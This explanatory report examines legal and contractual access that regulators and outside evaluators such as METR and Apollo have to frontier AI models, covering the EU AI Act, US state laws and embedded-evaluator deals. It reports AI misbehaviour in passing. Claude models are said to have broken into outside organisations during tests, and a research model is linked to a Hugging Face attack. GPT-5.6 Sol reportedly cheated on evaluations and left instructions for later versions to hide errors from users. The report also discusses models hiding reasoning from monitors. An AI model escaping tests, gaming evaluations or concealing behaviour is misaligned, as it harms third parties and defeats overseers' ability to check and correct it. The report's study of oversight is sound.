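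After a model's release, the Code asks signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, including the company's policy on disclosing vulnerabilities. That policy may delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

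These are better terms than evaluators have often had, but the company publishes the selection criteria and picks the evaluators. The Code gives rejected organisations no right to test the model.

### The first requests, August to December 2026

The Commission sent the first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because Euractiv was already reporting them on 26 August. The Commission asked the makers of some of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing the models, how they monitor use after release, how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. This may have been the first time that a regulator with the power to fine these companies had asked about evaluators' access. The Commission sent separate questions about copyright and training data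 to more than 30 companies.

The Commission then took up the summer's incidents: the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged the documents insufficient.

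On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which ones had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Virkkunen told ECO and other outlets that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves don't always know what their agents have been doing. The power to demand records is then of limited use, because the company may never have made the ones the regulator needs. A regulator might have to tell companies in advance what to log, and then check that they do.

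The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

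So the Commission has asked questions but, as far as the public knows, has not yet used its power to examine a model. It may not be ready to. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was still building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Uuk also describes an open letter from civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The legal authority to examine weights won't help much if the AI Office has too few people who know how to examine them.

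### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. The report must state how far they involved third-party evaluators, but a developer that involved none can comply by saying so. The law doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor, and it gives auditors no right of access.

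Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The state's public-records law doesn't cover these reports. In the documents they publish, developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

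The definition of a critical safety incident is rather narrow. Losing control of a model counts if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model could therefore escape from a test and break into another company's servers without the incident clearly meeting either description.

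California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in that much in less than 20 minutes. The law's protection for employees who report dangers and its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk may have more effect. A state that sues a developer can also usually demand documents through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, so Attorney General Rob Bonta's case against OpenAI could bring out material that the company would never put in an SB 53 report.

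Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, were about AI auditors and certifiers. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers who chose certification get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. As introduced, neither bill would have forced developers to give auditors access.

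New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles SB 53. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act relies on disclosure by the developer. It does not require the developer to hire an outside auditor, and it does not give auditors the right to examine the model.

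Illinois' SB 315 goes further, requiring annual independent audits from 2028. It is the only one of these state measures built around regular outside checks, but requiring a company to have an audit does not in itself give the auditor a right to see particular evidence. If a company refused to hand over the transcripts of a failed safety test, an auditor with a legal right of access could insist. An auditor with only a contract could note the refusal in the report or resign, and the company could look for a more accommodating auditor the following year. The value of the Illinois audits will depend a great deal on what happens when a company refuses such a request.

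### Access by agreement

The FRONTIER Act is a federal bill, so it won't require anyone to share anything unless Congress passes it. For now, the federal government gets access to unreleased models mainly through CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers.

The public knows little about the terms of these agreements. When the government announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, it said the centre would get access to major new models before and after their release, and would work with the companies on research into evaluating and reducing risks. The announcement didn't specify how many days of testing the centre would get, whether it could see anything beyond the model's outputs, or whether it could publish its results without the company's approval. Outsiders who hear that the government "tested" a model therefore can't tell what the testing involved.

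The American centre and the UK AI Security Institute can object to a release and suggest changes, but they can't stop it. The British institute has stressed that it isn't a regulator and doesn't certify models as safe. Developers have acted on both bodies' findings before, and governments can also apply pressure informally, especially to companies that want public contracts. But a developer that disagrees with a finding may release the model anyway, and may be less willing to submit the next one.

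The White House Accord, which the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary too. Its promise of an outside auditor or evaluator gives nobody a right to see anything. A company that broke that promise would risk bad publicity, and perhaps a lawsuit if it had misled customers or investors.

| Source of access | Status | Who gets information | What the developer provides |
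|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents and answers; access to models, up to the level employees have |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Evaluators the developer selects | Models for testing, with two exceptions before release |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The public and a state office | Risk frameworks, model reports, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use |
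| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The public and the state | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | An independent auditor | An annual audit |
| Agreements with the US and UK institutes | Voluntary | The two institutes | Models before release, on terms that are mostly private |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | An auditor or evaluator | Whatever the two sides agree |

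### Models used only inside the company

The EU has by far the strongest powers in the table, but they may not extend to some of the riskiest models. Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers have argued this exclusion puts testing outside the Commission's powers.

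OpenAI's own technical report found that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes this finding and argues that the Act may apply even to models that a company never releases.

One argument for that case is that the research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, and a model attacking another company's servers is arguably operating in those conditions. Another is that Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that come from developing their models. Some of Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This second argument seems more useful for oversight, because it would let the Commission ask about precautions before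 anything went wrong, but Article 55 applies only to models that meet the Act's definition.

The Commission seems to prefer a narrower position. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this view, the Commission could investigate an escape but might have no say over the test environment beforehand. Reporting duties have similar limits. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the Act may not cover future incidents.

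California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use of models, but the state receives only the developer's own summary of the risks and has no power under the law to examine the model. If the European Commission opens proceedings over the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic may well argue that the EU AI Act never applied to the tests, and the EU's courts might have to decide.

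## What do contracts let outside evaluators examine and say?

A contract between an outside evaluator and a developer sets what the evaluator may examine, how long the work may take and what the evaluator may say about it publicly. Most evaluators work from outside the company, testing the model through an API or reading documents the company sends them. Teams that work inside a company for a few weeks have their own terms.

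### The 2023 pilots

In 2023 METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people took this for an audit, but METR later said the work consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. ARC Evals had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), promising to keep what it learned secret. It had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect the models' release.

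The access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. OpenAI provided several early versions of GPT-4, but ARC Evals could not fine-tune them and never received the version released to customers. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version could handle longer texts and solve problems better than the ones tested, and that a reliable judgment would require fine-tuning and testing that version.

### What the evaluator may examine

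The scope of a contract determines which questions an evaluator can answer. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it asked METR and others to review its fine-tuning experiments rather than run their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which sets out the company's rules for outside testers, says this was because few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. That is probably true, but the arrangement meant the reviewers could judge only the experiments OpenAI had decided to run. OpenAI did publish which of the reviewers' recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others.

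Sometimes an evaluator's own limits narrow the scope of its review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI might take over scientific research, but not Anthropic's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. METR says it lacks the expertise to compare automation across such fields. Someone who hears that "METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report" could easily assume the review was much broader.

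Under OpenAI's rules, evaluators by default get models that are ready or nearly ready for the public. They get helpful-only versions or private information when OpenAI judges that an evaluation needs them. The terms have clearly improved since 2023. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought. But METR warned that future models might learn to hide misbehaviour from the company's monitoring, and that no ordinary pre-release evaluation could rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to internal systems.

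Where a contract doesn't provide access, an evaluator can ask the developer to put its claims in writing. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic responded to a list of assumptions, such as that METR was reading the model's actual reasoning rather than a summary, and that nobody had trained the model to conceal relevant abilities. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR also got permission to check the answers in private interviews with staff, but had held only one by the time it published.

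In one of its answers, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been an honest mistake, but METR would not have learned it was wrong without the right to ask follow-up questions.

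The timing of a review affects what it can achieve. METR spent nine weeks on the review of automated research, from 6 March to 8 May 2026, far longer than evaluators usually get before a release. But the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already on sale, so the review came too late to influence the launch. METR relied partly on the lack of credible reports of the feared ability after months of public use, evidence that an evaluator working before the launch would not have had.

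### What the evaluator must keep secret

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. The confidentiality clause covers what OpenAI tells the evaluator about its business and technology, as well as the evaluator's own work product. It also covers the terms of the contract itself, so an evaluator who thought they were unfair would need permission to quote them.

The restrictions are tightest for the most revealing tests. Under the publication clause, an evaluator's results are confidential if OpenAI hasn't released the tested version of the model by the planned publication date. Results from a helpful-only version stay confidential even after the product launches, because the public never gets that version. The evaluator would need OpenAI's written permission to disclose any of them.

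Under one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and the evaluator may disclose what a law or court order requires. None of the excerpts contains an exception for warning a regulator on the evaluator's own initiative, though whistleblower laws might protect the people involved.

Secrecy can also stop evaluators from sharing findings with each other. METR got Anthropic's permission to talk to Apollo Research about what Apollo had observed in an early version of Claude Opus 4. Without such permission, two evaluators could each notice part of a problem and never learn what the other had found.

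METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that lets staff comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information. Outside official communications, staff should also avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no laboratory has a model close to being able to do a certain task, because a remark like that from someone who has seen unreleased models could reveal a secret. The policy is sensible, but it prevents some of the best-informed people outside the companies from speaking freely about how capable AI has become.

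### Who approves publication

OpenAI's contract excerpts require evaluators to submit anything they want to publish for written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit its review to those two grounds.

METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, and said this was true of no other report on its website. Within a year, METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments, its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had all gone through some form of developer review. METR attributes OpenAI's approval requirement to the sensitive information it received, so deeper access seems to have brought tighter control over publication.

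When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the report for confidential material but not try to change its conclusions. METR says it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone, and that it could freely publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Either side can drop an informal understanding, and a company might do so if a damaging report arrived the week before a launch.

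METR reported in the published summary that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and that the cheating kept it from reliably measuring the model's abilities. OpenAI approved the summary, which is decent evidence that it wasn't using its approval power to suppress unfavorable findings. But under these contracts the public only reads reports that a developer has approved, and if a developer blocked one, the evaluator might not be free to say so.

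### Why developers want to see the text first

METR itself calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property, and points out that companies can share more technical detail if they know it won't be shared further. An evaluator who has studied a system for only a few weeks can also make mistakes or fail to realize that a detail is sensitive.

The industry's position is more restrictive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. It also recommends that assessors show they can keep information safe before they receive it. This demand is fair because attackers target evaluators too. In 2026, METR disclosed two incidents in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes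 the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Somebody has to decide what is "minimum necessary" before the work begins, but evaluators often learn what they need only during it. METR would probably not have received the details about pressure on the chain of thought if Anthropic had decided at the start that its first answer was enough. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that the quality of outside evaluators' methods varies, so a developer may reasonably want to respond to a poor study before it is published. The Forum lists rules for sharing findings among the problems still to solve, without proposing who should make the final decision.

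A draft report may contain errors, trade secrets or dangerous details, which is a good reason to let the developer comment on it and request specific cuts, but a much weaker reason to let the developer approve its conclusions. Sometimes a conclusion can itself reveal a secret. For example, "This unreleased model is far ahead of anything on the market" is both a finding about risk and commercially valuable information. But an evaluator could usually rephrase such a sentence without dropping the warning.

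### Drafts and redactions

Anthropic has tried a more open arrangement with METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* describes the exercise partly as practice for a time when the company might have to rely on such a report. Anthropic gave METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts.

METR found the cuts justified after considering how extensive they were, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts fairly balanced Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. It also persuaded Anthropic to tell readers about certain estimates METR had seen, though the estimates themselves stayed secret.

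There were five cuts in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security. METR considered all five cuts defensible but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. Ordinary readers could not have made even these small corrections, because they could not see the text that was cut.

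This kind of check covers only text that a company wrote and then removed, so it can miss evidence the company never included. Anthropic's section on automated research had no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. METR did not review whether leaving out that evidence was appropriate.

When evaluators and companies exchange drafts, the public may not see problems that the company fixes before publication. An early draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, while the published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR explains that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime. This improved the report but hid how many problems the first version had, so in 2026 METR began publishing two reviews of each report, one of the original text and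 one that allowed for the corrections it expected. METR (2026) recommends that people read the first. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR also marked the criticisms it had dropped because of private explanations from Anthropic, so readers at least know that it had raised them.

The review of automated research put some strain on these terms. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so it covered both a 40% chance and no chance at all. Five employees initially chose other answers. After following up with them, Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.

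METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate, although it agreed, on other grounds, that the risk was very low. Anthropic had the power to veto the review, but it let METR publish and asked for no redactions. It had also allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR still wants future agreements to let the developer redact a review but not veto it. The criticism doesn't seem to have ended METR's relationship with Anthropic, since METR reviewed two sections of the company's next risk report that autumn.

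### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's largest outside engagement so far did not include the veto. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to assess whole companies periodically, instead of single models before release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first round, and METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in May. The report runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

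Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report without the information the companies withheld. A week before publication, it sent them a draft, explicitly for notice rather than approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. This let the companies correct errors without giving them power over the conclusions.

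Each company could, however, remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. It did not flag the removal of some interesting supporting details. Readers have to rely on METR's assurance that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report says so.

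METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relationships with the companies affected both the design of the process and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist a redaction. In some cases it held back an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful editor might have cut those claims anyway. But if METR was stricter with unflattering claims than with equally weak flattering ones, its report would be more favorable to the companies than the evidence supports, even if every sentence in it was true.

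METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It may have had to, since a company that expected to come last would have had little reason to join. But customers, investors and legislators would like to know which developer is the most careless, and an industry-wide report puts less pressure on that company to improve.

### Leaving without a word

A company could withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report for any reason, without public disclosure, until it approved the use of its private information. METR had prepared the private reports by then, so a company could have seen METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay.

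Suppose six companies join such an exercise, and the evaluator's private reports find serious problems at three of them. Two of those three then leave, so the public report covers four companies, one of which has serious problems. Readers would think a quarter of the companies had serious problems, when the evaluator had found them in half. This could happen even if every statement in the report were accurate and the evaluator had resisted all pressure to soften it. The example is invented, but when companies can leave silently, readers of a real report cannot tell whether something similar happened.

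The option can also affect the report even if nobody uses it. An evaluator that argues too hard over one sentence risks losing everything it has learned about that company, so it has a reason to give way on small points. This fits METR's admission that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

METR let companies leave silently to maintain good relations with them, and this may well have made them more willing to try something that had no template. Much of the bias would disappear if the evaluator could name the participants at the start. A company could still leave, but people would ask why. In this respect, Anthropic's veto over the review of automated research may have been less dangerous than the right to leave silently, because the public knew the review existed.

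| Engagement | What METR or its predecessor received | The developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots, 2023 | For GPT-4, early versions without fine-tuning | No right for the evaluator to disclose its findings |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model and sensitive private information | OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | The full report, internal evidence and written answers | Review before publication; Anthropic made no changes |
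| Anthropic's section on automated research, May 2026 | A private supplement and answers to questions | A veto, which Anthropic didn't use; METR could announce the review |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and private information from four companies | No veto; redaction of a company's own information; silent exit |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version and raw chain of thought | OpenAI's approval |

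The terms have not improved steadily. METR called the lack of a veto over the Frontier Risk Report a meaningful improvement, but the following month its work was again subject to OpenAI's approval.

### Who pays the evaluator

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies mainly on donations from others, and its listed donors include individuals, the UK AI Security Institute, and foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office.

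METR's rule about gifts from AI company employees used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual lab staff, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. Another was that several companies let METR use their models for free for general research, even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them. METR still accepts this free use, and a company could presumably end it without breaking any promise about a particular evaluation.

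OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. That rules out the most direct financial pressure, but an evaluator that relies on this income will still want the next contract, and OpenAI decides who gets it.

Relying on donations may not work for the whole field. METR is well known and can raise large sums, but a small group that specialises in, say, the security of laboratory equipment may not find donors who will give that much. OpenAI argues that testers need stable funding, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that the field can't reach the depth and scale it needs without a clear economic model.

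## What can evaluators working inside AI companies see and publish?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same that day. By the end of November both companies had signed up embedded evaluators. The terms differ a good deal between the two companies and, in OpenAI's case, from what Altman had promised.

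### The promises

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed giving evaluators ongoing access to an AI company. They would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models, and the training that produces them, are aligned, meaning that the models do what their developers intend. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

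Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes terms under which evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers, direct contact with employees and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

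Amodei's reason was that Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singles out this line. METR had run into this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports from outside, since it couldn't look for evidence the reports had left out. An evaluator working in Anthropic's offices with access to its systems might find that evidence.

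Altman's promise was much shorter. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that he agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-level access to its systems.

"Employee-like" is a vague standard, because employees of a secretive company don't all see the same things. But most can read the internal chat, ask a colleague a question without getting permission, and check a month later whether anything has changed.

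### The negotiations over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. They said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, although Amodei had publicly promised the opposite three weeks earlier. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, one person said.

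By these accounts, the companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer would protect secrets, but the company would also learn what the evaluators were looking for. To prevent this, the EU's rules let the European Commission switch off a company's logs of its evaluators' work. A ban on working at two companies would be difficult for a field with so few experts. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any ban the companies imposed can't cover whole organisations, though it might cover individuals.

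Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

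OpenAI's answer is hard to reconcile with the contracts it had signed that summer. In June its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had a researcher inside OpenAI, testing how it monitors its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future, so OpenAI may have been describing the terms it was moving towards.

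### What Anthropic granted

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. The six METR employees have office space, company hardware and nearly the same access to internal systems as its risk teams, but they cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA.

Excluding customer data is hard to object to, since customers never agreed to let METR read their conversations. But it means METR can't see for itself how people misuse the models. Without details of the architecture, some studies of a model's internals will be harder or impossible.

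METR's lack of access to privileged information may matter most after an accident. Communications with lawyers to seek or give legal advice are generally privileged, and a company that expects a lawsuit involves its lawyers early, so its most candid account of what went wrong may be in a memo that METR can't read. Logs don't normally become privileged just because a lawyer has looked at them, so METR could still try to reconstruct the events from those.

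CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. If Anthropic removed the date on which a monitoring system failed, for example, METR could tell readers that it considered the redaction unjustified and that the missing detail affected its conclusion. Readers could then ask Anthropic about the redaction.

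Only METR gets these terms. It is on the top tier of three that Anthropic is developing for evaluator access. Evaluators on the bottom tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.

SecureBio is on the bottom tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Caution is reasonable with this subject, since one careless paragraph could help somebody build a weapon. But Anthropic must approve SecureBio's text and will then decide whether to expand its access and publication rights, which gives SecureBio some reason to be agreeable.

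In September, Anthropic named Faculty, which is part of Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is to work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic had not yet settled what evaluators could see or how they would report it. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. That trust is harder to earn because Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic, so a damaging report could cost Accenture much more than its fee. Anthropic will also have the right to approve Faculty's reports if it counts Faculty as a new firm. METR, which takes no money from Anthropic, doesn't need Anthropic's approval.

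Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator.

### What OpenAI granted

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Under the terms, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, each assessor gets a subject, an agreed scope and the access that OpenAI and the assessor think the subject needs.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage such subversion, that models don't attempt it even in tough tests, that they haven't tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI already has some reason to worry, because it found that GPT-5.6 Sol had left instructions during training telling later versions of itself to hide errors and unwanted behaviour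 from users, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. The company may restrict Apollo's access on security, technical or intellectual-property grounds.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and sample saved copies of the model, records of its actions, and alerts from the monitoring system. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a wider investigation, asking to analyse internal incidents and giving the Hugging Face attack as an example. The two have only preliminarily agreed on a further study of OpenAI's monitoring.

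Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but it is odd for a company to choose an evaluator it recently considered buying.

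Some of this access goes further than what evaluators had before. In January, Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that appeared to give evaluators more than general information about training data. OpenAI has now promised Apollo the relevant data itself, along with records of how it intervened in training. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio.

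Critics complain that these are commissioned studies, each on a set topic. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack, the chat software staff use to discuss their work. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. Transluce's follow-up would come closest to checking this, if it goes ahead.

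OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. ITPro reports that OpenAI also presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Those commitments are worded loosely enough for OpenAI to meet them easily, but Altman had promised more than they require.

| | Anthropic, 15 October | OpenAI, 16 November |
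|---|---|---|
| Who | METR, six people; SecureBio and Faculty on narrower terms | Apollo Research (six people), METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
| How long | Ongoing, according to the September promise | Pilots, such as four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Subject | For METR: risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate topic for each assessor |
| Access | For METR: internal systems, close to what the company's risk teams have | Selected models, data, code and records, depending on the topic |
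| Off limits | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Slack; whatever falls outside the agreed scope |
| Talking to staff | Direct contact, according to the September promise | Pre-approved employees; others only after OpenAI has been told |
| Company's power over reports | For METR: no veto, narrow redactions. For SecureBio: approval | Redaction of confidential information. For Apollo: also the rule on employees' statements |
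| Evaluator's answer to a redaction | METR can question it in public | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions |

### What employees tell evaluators

OpenAI pre-approves which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't pre-approved.

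Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitoring system was down for a weekend in August while agents were running. If Apollo has the system's logs and they show a gap, it can publish the finding. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the outage. If OpenAI confirms it, Apollo could quote an official statement, which is better evidence than one engineer's memory. If OpenAI declines, Apollo could tell readers that it asked for a statement about monitoring and didn't get one.

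There is a fair case for this rule, since employees sometimes misremember events or know only part of a story. Publishing a claim based on gossip would be unfair to the company and embarrassing for Apollo. Apollo may also disclose a refusal, so OpenAI can't avoid an awkward question without risking publicity.

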